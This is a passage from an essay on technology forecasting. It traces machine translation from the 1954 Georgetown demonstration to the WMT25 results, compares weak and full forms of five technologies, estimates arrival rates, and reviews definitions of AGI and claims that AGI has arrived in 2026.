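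## Machine translation from rough drafts to general use

Machine translation first worked without human help on only one kind of text, just as driverless taxis first worked without human help only in a small area. Decades passed before machine translation came close to the full goal.

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University held a demonstration in New York of a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The program used only 250 words and six grammar rules, but according to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

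Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem called the goal "fully automatic high quality translation". A machine would have to match a qualified translator without anyone correcting its work. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he argued that this would not happen in the foreseeable future.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy called John who finds the toy box he was looking for. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a child's playpen. English speakers choose the playpen at once because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Dictionaries and grammars don't include that fact, so a program that relied on them would have to guess.

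Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the early research, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who add what they already know. When colleagues proposed giving a machine that knowledge, he answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts because they can infer them when needed. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer facts the way people do.

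Bar-Hillel conceded that sentences like this might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, a translation service that promised work as good as a qualified translator's would need a human editor.

Bar-Hillel also warned that early progress was misleading. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles 16 words and leaves three options for each of the other four, 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. The program has ruled out more than 99 percent of the versions, but a fifth of the words, the hardest ones, are still undecided. He called the mistake of trusting such progress the "80% fallacy". He expected the last 20 percent of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent to remain out of reach forever.

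Bar-Hillel's advice was to stop waiting for the full goal and build partly automated systems. A section heading in his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), describes commercial systems of this kind as attainable in the near future. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) thought it "quite certain" that machines working alone would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific texts.

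### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the US agencies funding machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the following April the Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. The committee printed samples from four programs that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. The US Air Force's program translated the Russian for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

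Reading tests confirmed the poor quality. People who read the Air Force program's unedited physics translations were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editing reduced the comprehension gap to 13 percent in physics, but only from 25 to 23 percent in the earth sciences.

After editing, the Air Force's machine translations also cost more than human ones, at $36 per 1,000 Russian words compared with the $33 that contract translators charged. The average edited machine translation took 109 days. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

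ALPAC recommended funding linguistics as a science, along with practical aids for human translators. It praised a German military agency that used a computer to print a glossary for each document. In a small trial, translators without such a glossary took 66 percent longer on average.

According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years. The report put government spending over the previous decade at $20 million, though Hutchins thinks US research on machine translation may have received only $12–13 million. Still, projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Georgetown had already lost its funding in 1963.

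ALPAC was right about quality, but it judged demand almost entirely by what US agencies and scientists needed translated from Russian. One government programme received five times as many requests for free translations as it could meet. The committee did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". That remark turned out to be a good guide to the later market, as millions of people were using online translation by 2018.

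### Useful translation without the full goal

Long before then, people had found uses for machine translation by giving up one of the goal's requirements. The developers of METEO, a Canadian system, gave up range by translating only weather forecasts. Kittredge (1981) explains that researchers at the University of Montreal had found the grammar of ordinary language too large for any computer's working memory. A government translator suggested forecasts, which are repetitive and limited in scope.

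METEO began translating Canadian forecasts from English into French on 25 May 1977. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that the program passed a whole sentence to a human translator if a word was missing from its dictionary or the sentence did not fit its grammar. The weather office had about 18,000 words to translate each day and submitted 11,000 of them to METEO, which handled some 80 percent of those without help, or about half of the office's output. The translators could not reread the sentences that METEO had accepted, so the 80 percent measures coverage more than accuracy.

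A Level 4 taxi has a similar limit, since it drives itself only within a set area. METEO's domain was tiny. Macklovitch (1984) reports that Canada's Translation Bureau translated 276 million words in 1981–82. METEO translated about three million a year, little more than 1 percent of that. Thouin wrote that the system's linguistic model had reached "some kind of ceiling" and that extra work on rarer cases did not seem economic.

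Other users accepted lower quality. A rough translation can show what a foreign text is about and whether it is worth paying for a proper translation. ALPAC's reading tests compared rough translations with human ones, but many readers would otherwise have no translation.

Without full automation, a person has to correct the machine's draft. Hutchins reports that of 22 translators who tried this for ALPAC, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight easier and six about the same.

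A rough calculation shows why the benefit can be small. Suppose that checking a sentence takes a share r of the time needed to translate it, and that the editor has to retranslate a share p of the sentences. As a multiple of the time that ordinary translation takes, the work then takes

r + p

If checking a machine translation takes 40 percent of the time needed to translate from scratch, and half the sentences need redoing, the editor saves only 10 percent. If only one sentence in 20 needs redoing, the saving rises to 55 percent. It can't exceed 60 percent while someone checks every sentence, so the last step to full automation saves more time than one would expect from the few remaining errors.

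METEO made the translators' work more pleasant. Before it arrived, few stayed in the weather section for more than six months because the texts were so dull. By the time Thouin wrote, all but one had been there for at least two or three years. The service had also expanded across Canada without adding staff. The Translation Bureau employed about 1,800 people, and its workload had almost quadrupled since 1968–69 as official bilingualism spread. But METEO did such a small part of the Bureau's work that its history can't show what happens to translators when machines can handle most texts.

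### The parity claim of 2018

Researchers at Microsoft reported meeting the quality requirement for one kind of text in one pair of languages. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested their system on news articles from WMT, an annual translation contest. They found that its translations were at "human parity" with those of professional translators and significantly better than those of non-professionals recruited online.

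Two other groups re-examined the claim that year, Läubli and colleagues in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* and Toral and colleagues in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity in Neural Machine Translation*. They showed that the result weakened when raters judged whole documents, when the raters were professional translators, and when the texts were originally written in Chinese.

Translations should be evaluated as whole documents because some errors are invisible in a single sentence, such as a name that changes spelling halfway through an article. Suppose one sentence in 20 contains such an error. Someone who rates sentences separately will notice none of them, but a 20-sentence article has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one. Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" also needs context, because "pen" is ambiguous without the earlier mention of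 a toy box.

The original language matters because translated text tends to keep patterns from the language it came from. A Chinese article that was translated from English is easier to translate back into English than a news article originally written in Chinese.

The Microsoft system could therefore reach parity on one test but fall short on a stricter one. Such claims continued after the dispute. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined new claims from WMT's 2019 contest, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) proposed how to test claims of parity.

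### Machines and professional translators in 2025

By 2025 WMT's organisers had adopted two of the critics' conditions. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used texts written in the source language and showed them to raters in context. They also chose difficult texts where they could. Professional agencies supplied human translations for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated.

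The best machine translation ranked above the human one in nine of the 15 pairs, tied with it in one and ranked below it in five. The table gives average scores out of 100 for ten of the pairs.

| Languages | Human | Best machine | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
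| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Paid native speakers |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | One university annotator |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | One university annotator |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Paid native speakers |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Paid native speakers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Paid native speakers |

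The choice of raters may still matter. Professional translators or linguists rated six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation came first or tied for first in five of those. University annotators or paid native speakers rated the other nine, and the human translation came first in only one. The two groups rated different languages, and the human translations came from different agencies, so the raters may not be the cause of the difference.

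A researcher with experience of translation re-rated 40 of the Serbian documents and found serious faults in the official ratings, including made-up words that nobody had marked as errors. The researcher still placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the human translation. But the agencies' translations may not have been edited as carefully as a published book or sworn document would be, so the result does not show that Gemini beats the best human work.

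Results for languages with little training data varied widely. Machines did well in Bhojpuri, which is spoken in India and Nepal. In Maasai, an East African language, they often wrote Swahili instead, and Kocmi and colleagues call the quality largely unusable. The human Maasai translation scored about as badly, and the raters barely agreed with one another, so the similar scores are not evidence that machines match human translators. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write standard Arabic.

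Speech was the hardest to translate, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. Specialist terms and unusual spelling also caused problems. Fiction scored highest, but the English source was a single amateur story, and raters who mark errors may miss a loss of style.

A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for every language pair but one, yet human raters usually preferred other systems. Its developers had trained it using similar automatic scores, which may explain the difference.

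WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system in its next contest and to stop using automatic scores to decide which ones to drop. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in all 23 translation directions. It generates several versions of each passage, and language models then compare the versions in pairs and vote for the best. The systems in the 2025 contest are at least a year old, so its results probably understate what machines can do now.

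Machines have clearly done what Bar-Hillel said in 1962 they never would, since they now approach qualified translators in many languages and surpass some of them. It is harder to check whether they meet his 1960 standard, which requires serious mistakes to be rare enough for a client to do without an editor. A system can have a good average score and still produce a few disastrous sentences. The arrival date varies, as it does for taxis, but here by language and type of text. Machines may already have met the standard for English to Czech news, 48 years or less after METEO began, but they have not yet met it for Maasai.

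### Where the final method came from

METEO did not grow into a general translator because its developers wrote its rules for weather forecasts, and those rules were of little use for a contract or a novel. All but one of the outside entries to WMT in 2025 used generative language models, which learn from very large collections of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, is a general-purpose model.

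Bar-Hillel was largely right about what translation requires, but wrong to think that no program could acquire the necessary knowledge. A language model can learn from its training text that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, so nobody has to compile the universal encyclopedia by hand. Language models work by learning statistical patterns, although his 1960 survey criticized the "overestimation of statistics". They can also take in far more context than early programs could, as Weaver had hoped. In the 2025 contest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated 97 percent of the material as whole documents.

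Some earlier work was still useful. WMT's recommended training data includes European Parliament and United Nations texts that people had translated for other purposes. According to Hutchins, ALPAC's experiment on measuring translation quality influenced many later evaluations. Specialised training also still helps. A small open model adapted for translation beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at translating English into Chinese.

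Systran's history shows how completely the method changed. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and built a forerunner of the Systran system. In 2025 Systran entered WMT with an adapted language model.

METEO's coverage leveled off around 1980, but tracking it would not have helped a forecaster predict when a general translator would arrive. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave ALPAC a more useful forecast. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would obtain the basic knowledge it needed.

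## What the five cases share and where they differ

Of the five goals, only machine translation has arguably been achieved, and only for some languages and kinds of text. The table gives one date for each weak form, though other dates are defensible.

| Full goal | Weak form | Requirement dropped | Date of weak form | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent artificial heart | An assist pump that patients keep for life | Replacing the natural heart | 2002 | Assist pumps are routine; total hearts are still a bridge to transplant |
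| Supersonic flight as the normal way to travel far | Concorde | Ordinary fares and routes over land | 1976 | No supersonic airliner in service since 2003 |
| A fault-tolerant quantum computer | Google's sampling contest | Error correction and a useful task | 2019 | Small calculations with logical qubits |
| A car that drives itself anywhere | Waymo's taxis in Phoenix | Driving outside a mapped area | 2020 | Public service in at least 14 US cities |
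| Translation as good as a qualified translator's, with no editor | METEO | Any text other than weather forecasts | 1977 | Ahead of professional translations in some languages, unusable in others |

In four of the five cases, the weak form worked well within a limited domain: a few ocean routes, one artificial task, one mapped city, or one type of text. The assist pump instead leaves part of the job to the natural heart. Only the taxis can approach the full goal just by expanding the area they serve.

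### Three effects on the full goal

A weak form can delay the full goal by absorbing demand for it, so that fewer people will pay for the rest of the work. It can also bring the full goal closer by supplying money and knowledge. If its developers avoided the hardest problem, its arrival is poor evidence about when the full goal will follow. All three can apply to the same technology.

Economists have studied absorbed demand in energy, where natural gas is a partial substitute for clean electricity. Gas emits less carbon than coal but far more than wind or solar power. US production of gas from shale rose more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues built a model in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (2024) in which researchers choose between improving fossil-fuel technology and improving clean technology. In the model, cheap gas makes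 fossil-fuel power more competitive, which raises the reward for improving it. Some researchers then switch from clean to fossil-fuel technology, and clean technology improves more slowly than it would have without cheap gas.

When the model uses figures for the US electricity sector, the gas boom cuts emissions by about 4.5 percent in the short run but raises them by 30 to 35 percent by 2100. The switch to clean power never happens if US policy stays as it was from 2006 to 2020, and happens late if the Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies become permanent. A substitute can therefore delay or block a better technology, depending on who else is paying for research.

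The patent record fits this account. Acemoglu and colleagues report that renewable energy's share of US patents fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. But renewable patents also declined relative to fossil-fuel patents in France and Germany, which do not exploit shale gas. They answer that European inventors sell worldwide and that gas became more available in Europe too. Those explanations are reasonable, but they make it harder to separate the effect of shale gas from anything else that happened to renewable energy after 2009.

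Evidence from medicine is more mixed. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Impacts of first-in-class drug approvals on future in-class innovation*, approving the first drug for a disease is likely to encourage others, because it shows that success is possible and brings more patients into treatment. But a highly effective drug can make patients less willing to join trials of new ones, which raises the cost of development. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* describes a related difficulty, which is that new drugs have to compete with every good old one. Drug researchers call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new songs would struggle too if each had to be better than the Beatles.

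A mediocre weak form may therefore encourage work on its successor, while an excellent one makes the successor harder to test and sell. Heart pumps have gone from mediocre to excellent. The first permanent pumps only had to outperform drug treatment, but a total artificial heart would now have to compete with pumps that keep about 60 percent of patients alive for five years.

### Which effect fits which case

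Of the five cases, the artificial heart has the best evidence that a partial substitute absorbed demand for the original goal. Lee and Shekar (2014), in *Current state-of-the-art of device therapy for advanced heart failure*, wrote that the rapid expansion of assist pumps had "overshadowed" work on total hearts. They considered the need for a total heart debatable because most patients could manage with one or two assist pumps. Surgeons have also found ways to use assist pumps in patients who once needed a total heart. *Outcomes after SynCardia® temporary total artificial heart implantation*, which covers 196 patients at one hospital, reports that many people with failure of both ventricles now receive two assist pumps, or one with temporary support for the right side, and that surgeons have been implanting fewer total hearts in recent years.

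But total hearts had serious problems before assist pumps became a rival. When assist pumps were still only a promising area of research, a task force whose conclusions the National Academies summarise thought the most serious problem was the lack of materials fully compatible with blood. It also warned that external wires and hoses could lead to lethal infections. *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* (Fuchs and Kadio, 2026) reports that both problems remain, so a lack of customers can't be the whole explanation.

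Most of the medical need also remains. Bagley reports that more than 450,000 Americans die of heart failure each year, while surgeons performed about 4,500 heart transplants in 2024. Lee and Shekar put the deaths at only about 50,000, but even that is many times the number of transplants and new assist pumps combined. The pumps drew research money and the patients who were easiest to treat, but many others would still benefit from a better device.

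BiVACOR's designers also learned from the pumps, borrowing their levitated rotor. That may have brought a new problem. Fuchs and Kadio explain that rotary assist pumps subject blood to more shear, the force between layers of fluid moving at different speeds, than older pulsing hearts do. They give figures of 500 to 3,200 dynes per square centimetre for centrifugal assist pumps and 100 to 500 for pulsing hearts such as SynCardia. High shear breaks down a protein that blood needs for clotting, so patients bleed more easily. Carmat's pulsing heart left the protein intact in its first ten patients. BiVACOR's designers have tried to limit the damage by leaving wide gaps around the rotor.

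Assist pumps also don't have to take over the natural heart's work of releasing hormones and sensing pressure. Fuchs and Kadio argue that no machine has replaced those functions. Patients with assist pumps keep their natural hearts, so good results with the pumps can't show how well people would live for decades without a natural heart. I still think missing knowledge held back the artificial heart more than the loss of demand to assist pumps did, because the pulsing designs that lost their funding were likely to wear out anyway.

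Avoidance fits supersonic flight best. Airlines flew Concorde mainly over the ocean, where few people heard the boom, and charged fares high enough to cover the fuel. With 14 aircraft in service, they could not have met much demand, and wide-body jets met it instead. The noise problem remains unsolved, and US regulators may still add rules on take-off and landing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA proposes new framework for supersonic overland flight*.

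Concorde did not pay for a successor. Boom Supersonic's *Boom Year in Review 2025* reports that a $300 million funding round and revenue from its electricity-generating turbines fully support development of its Overture airliner. One customer, the AI infrastructure company Crusoe, has ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion. If Boom's account is right, demand for electricity is financing supersonic flight. Concorde may have helped by showing that some travellers will pay for speed, but that did not persuade anyone to build a replacement while Concorde was still flying.

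Quantum sampling contests are mainly another case of avoidance, because they don't require error correction, though they did push engineers to improve quantum gates. They absorbed no demand, since nobody needed the samples.

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of a weak form that attracts money. Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion investment round while providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and described itself as "no longer proving a concept". According to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*, the company's own figures showed 500,000 weekly rides in late March, and in November it was still saying "over half a million". Weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. Some of that increase may come from cars driving empty, a growing problem in California, Hubbard reports.

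The money is less certain to produce a car that can drive anywhere. Waymo planned to use it to expand to more than 20 additional cities, including Tokyo and London. The company should learn from driving in new traffic and, in those two cities, on the left side of the road. But driving in large cities can't show how the cars would cope with remote roads, which a Level 5 car must also handle. The demand that taxis absorb could become important later, once they serve most trips.

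METEO's developers also avoided the hard part of translation. Their system handled too little text to meet the demand for translation, and it gave later developers almost nothing to build on. Yet of the five cases, machine translation has come closest to its full goal. So if a partial substitute contributes almost nothing to the full goal, that is no reason to assume the goal is far away, because the missing piece can come from a field where nobody is looking for it.

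### An estimate of the lag

The five cases allow a rough estimate of how long a full goal takes to follow its weak form. The calculation is only an illustration, and its result depends on the dates chosen. *Outcome Through the Years of Left-Ventricular Assist Devices Therapy* gives 2002 for the first permanent assist pump, although the REMATCH trial began giving pumps in 1998 to people who could not have a transplant. For translation, the calculation assumes that the full goal arrived in 2023. The other four cases are censored in 2026, meaning that their full goals had not arrived by then.

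Averaging the completed lags would be a mistake. Only translation has one, 46 years, and the average would ignore four goals that people are still waiting for. Engineers face the same problem when they test light bulbs and most are still burning at the end of the test. They count the hours that every bulb has burned, including the survivors, and divide the number of failures by that total. Here the equivalent is the number of arrivals divided by the years of waiting:

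rate = 1 / (24 + 50 + 7 + 6 + 46) = 1 / 133 ≈ 0.75% a year

The terms in brackets are the waits for the artificial heart, supersonic travel, quantum computing, driverless cars and translation. The method assumes that every goal has the same fixed chance of being achieved each year. On that assumption, a goal whose weak form already exists has about a 7 percent chance of being achieved in the next ten years, and the median wait is 92 years.

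One arrival is very little evidence, so the uncertainty is large. Let m be the number of arrivals that a given rate would lead us to expect in 133 case-years. The upper limit is the rate at which seeing one arrival or none would be a 2.5 percent fluke:

e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57 and the rate is about 4.2% a year

The lower limit is the rate at which seeing even one arrival would be a 2.5 percent fluke:

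1 − e⁻ᵐ = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.025 and the rate is about 0.02% a year

The upper end of this 95 percent range is 220 times the lower end. Even if the dates are correct, the chance of arrival within ten years could be anywhere from 0.2 percent to 34 percent.

### How easily the estimate breaks

The next table uses different assumptions. The "earliest dates" row dates the heart case from Cooley's operation in 1969 and translation from the 1954 demonstration. The "latest dates" row uses the HeartMate II's approval for permanent use in 2010, the Chinese sampling experiment of 2021 and Microsoft's parity claim of 2018. In that row, the count of supersonic years also ends with Concorde's retirement.

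| Assumption | Arrivals | Case-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 1 | 133 | 0.75% |
| Heart dated from 1969 | 1 | 166 | 0.60% |
| Supersonic years stop in 2003 | 1 | 110 | 0.91% |
| Earliest dates | 1 | 189 | 0.53% |
| Latest dates | 1 | 59 | 1.7% |
| Translation still unmet | 0 | 136 | 0% |
| Fusion ignition added | 2 | 134 | 1.5% |

Moving the dates changes the rate by a factor of about three, much less than the statistical uncertainty. Whether translation counts as achieved matters more. If the full goal includes Maasai, there have been no arrivals and the best estimate falls to zero. Weak forms could still lead to full goals, since by the same 2.5 percent standard, 136 case-years without an arrival are compatible with a rate of up to 2.7 percent a year.

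The effect of adding fusion to the estimate depends on what the forecaster takes the researchers' goal to be. If the goal is ignition, the weak form is the National Ignition Facility's near miss in 2021. Success followed only 16 months later, in 2022, and adding this case doubles the rate. If the goal is a power station, the weak form is the 2022 shot. The case then adds four years of waiting without success, which lowers the rate slightly, to 0.73 percent.

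The original five cases also bias the rate downwards, because they were chosen as goals that stayed unmet long after a weak form appeared. Goals met soon after the weak form appeared are easy to overlook, since few people remember the time when only the weak form existed.

A constant rate is doubtful for other reasons. As a substitute improves, it absorbs demand for the original goal, which should make arrival less likely, while money and knowledge should make it more likely over time. If developers avoided the hardest problem, the chance may stay low for decades and then jump when somebody solves it, as happened in translation. We can't tell these patterns apart from one arrival. The rate is most useful as a warning against confident forecasts in either direction, since the cases are consistent with a wait of ten years or of several centuries.

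### Starting the clock when research begins

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses a related method to forecast AGI but starts counting much earlier. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived, but nothing about what the systems can do. Davidson asks what chance of AGI this person could reasonably assign. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

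The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Each year counts as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and every possible value of that chance is equally likely at first. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1 / (n + 2). The 64 failures by 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20 percent for the 16 years to 2036.

Davidson rejects this result because the rule begins with a 50 percent chance of success in the very first year. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91 percent chance of building AGI within a decade. He replaces the 50 percent with a much lower "first-trial probability", 1/N. In the version he prefers, the chance of success after n failures is

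1 / (N + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and k = 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

A further setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formulas above use one virtual success. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of work then fail, the estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson considers the fall to 1/600 too large a reaction.

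Most of the result depends on the first-trial probability, which Davidson takes from several reference classes. The one he trusts most is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list includes only goals that people reached, so its bias is the opposite of that in the five cases here, and he lowers his estimate to allow for this. Another class is notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. He regards all the arguments as fairly weak and chooses a range from 1 in 1000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

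Instead of calendar years, Davidson also tries counting each 1 percent increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power behind the largest system, as a trial. Both have grown quickly, so more trials fit into each year, and the central estimate for 2036 rises to 8 percent with researchers and 15 percent with computing power. After combining the methods and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he arrives at about 8 percent, with plausible values from 1 to 18 percent.

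Counting trials by effort instead of calendar years would also change the estimate from the five cases. The 23 years since Concorde retired count as 23 failures, but few people were working on a new supersonic airliner for much of that time. Davidson makes a similar correction for early history. When he starts counting in 5000 BC, he weights each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, which reduces the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials.

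### Starting the clock at the weak form

If we start counting when the weak form appears, there are fewer failures to count, so the estimate falls less. The table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical goal with 70 years of research behind it and a weak form that is four years old. The first-trial probabilities are Davidson's central figure, the rate from the five cases, and the top of its range.

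| First-trial probability | Ten-year chance, clock starts with research | Ten-year chance, clock starts at weak form |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 1/133 | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| 1/24 | 9.7% | 27% |

The starting date hardly matters when the first-trial probability is low, because a few decades of failure are unsurprising if success was likely to take centuries. Davidson finds the same for AGI. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises his probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 8.9 to 12 percent with 1/100.

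The more important change is to the first-trial probability, which is now the chance that the full goal arrives within a year of the weak form. Davidson thinks values above 1/50 are hard to justify, largely because ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. That reason no longer applies when researchers have already worked for decades and produced a weak form. The comparison also excludes goals that never produce a weak form, which should raise the probability further. But a forecaster now has to allow for absorbed demand, which could not have affected the goal before a substitute existed.

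The date of the later start is also open to dispute. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that AGI might come in degrees and that no "first trial" is clear-cut. A weak form gives the clock a visible event to start from, but that event may be no easier to agree on than the beginning of research. The artificial heart, for example, has plausible starting dates from 1969 to 2010.

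Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In some versions of his model, they have to complete several steps in order, and the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, the estimates from these versions are within a factor of two of the simpler version's, because the model includes no information about how many steps remain, and there might be only one. A weak form proves that certain steps are complete, which can justify a much higher estimate than a count of failed years would. But this applies only if the full goal requires those steps, and it did not require most of METEO's.

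## Which definitions of AGI existing systems meet

A forecaster can estimate when AGI will arrive by counting from its weak form only if existing systems are still only the weak form. But some of the people who build or supply these systems say that AGI has already arrived.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but presented this as a personal belief and left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". In the same post, he credited Nvidia's chips and said 400,000 more were coming. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) gives the post in full.

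Huang offered no definition of AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that OpenAI announced Astra from its official account with benchmark scores and did not mention AGI. Huang's financial interest is a reason to check his claim that AGI has arrived carefully, but not evidence that it is false. Checking it requires choosing among several definitions.

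### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't exclude physical work, which makes the threshold higher than it looks. If a third of all economically valuable work is physical and a software system can do none of it, the system would have to outperform humans at more than three-quarters of the rest to meet the definition.

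Astra also falls short on autonomy. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* still places Astra at a stage where software works within a specific domain and under close supervision, which few people would call highly autonomous.

According to Information Age, OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and The Next Web reports that Brockman used this version. The definition doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, or at what. No test would therefore settle a disagreement over whether Astra meets it between someone impressed by Astra's mathematics and someone who has watched Astra fail at an errand.

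*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts a report that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft contained a third definition, secret for a time, under which AGI is technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check whether a system meets this definition, but it measures commercial success more than general intelligence. A narrow product might meet it if it had no competitors, and a fully general system might fail to if rivals quickly copied it. OpenAI was losing money when Kahn wrote in March 2026.

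### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate a system by how many tasks it can do and how well it does them compared with people skilled at each task. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent" AGI has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI the 90th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the 99th percentile for the next level, "virtuoso", and lists the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow system at that level. A 2025 update of the original paper rated existing AI as "emerging" AGI, the level below competent.

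Google DeepMind has since proposed a way to measure the distance to AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then record what share of the people the system outperforms in each faculty. Kahn takes the paper to mean that AGI must at least match the median person in all ten.

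This lowers the bar in one way, because most adults in such a sample have no special skill at the task. A system could match them and still not be "competent" by the 2023 standard. But matching the median in all ten faculties is hard. If people's scores were independent across faculties, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would do it. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the share would be larger, though it could not exceed half.

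Nobody can apply the test yet. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems. They also report large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper and a founder of DeepMind, helped to popularise the term AGI. His own threshold, "minimal AGI", requires a system to manage "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". A system could meet it without being brilliant at anything, but would fail if it had even one serious weakness that ordinary people don't share.

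### Ten scores, one of them zero

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others scored real systems in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They took ten broad abilities from the leading theory of human intelligence, which is based on more than a century of test results, and scored each out of ten.

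OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine out of ten for general knowledge, and zero for storing long-term memories.

A total can hide a weakness like that. A system with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90, yet it would start every working day knowing nothing about the day before. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the observation that an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person seriously, and it varies how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. With scores s₁ to s₁₀, the measure is

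((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

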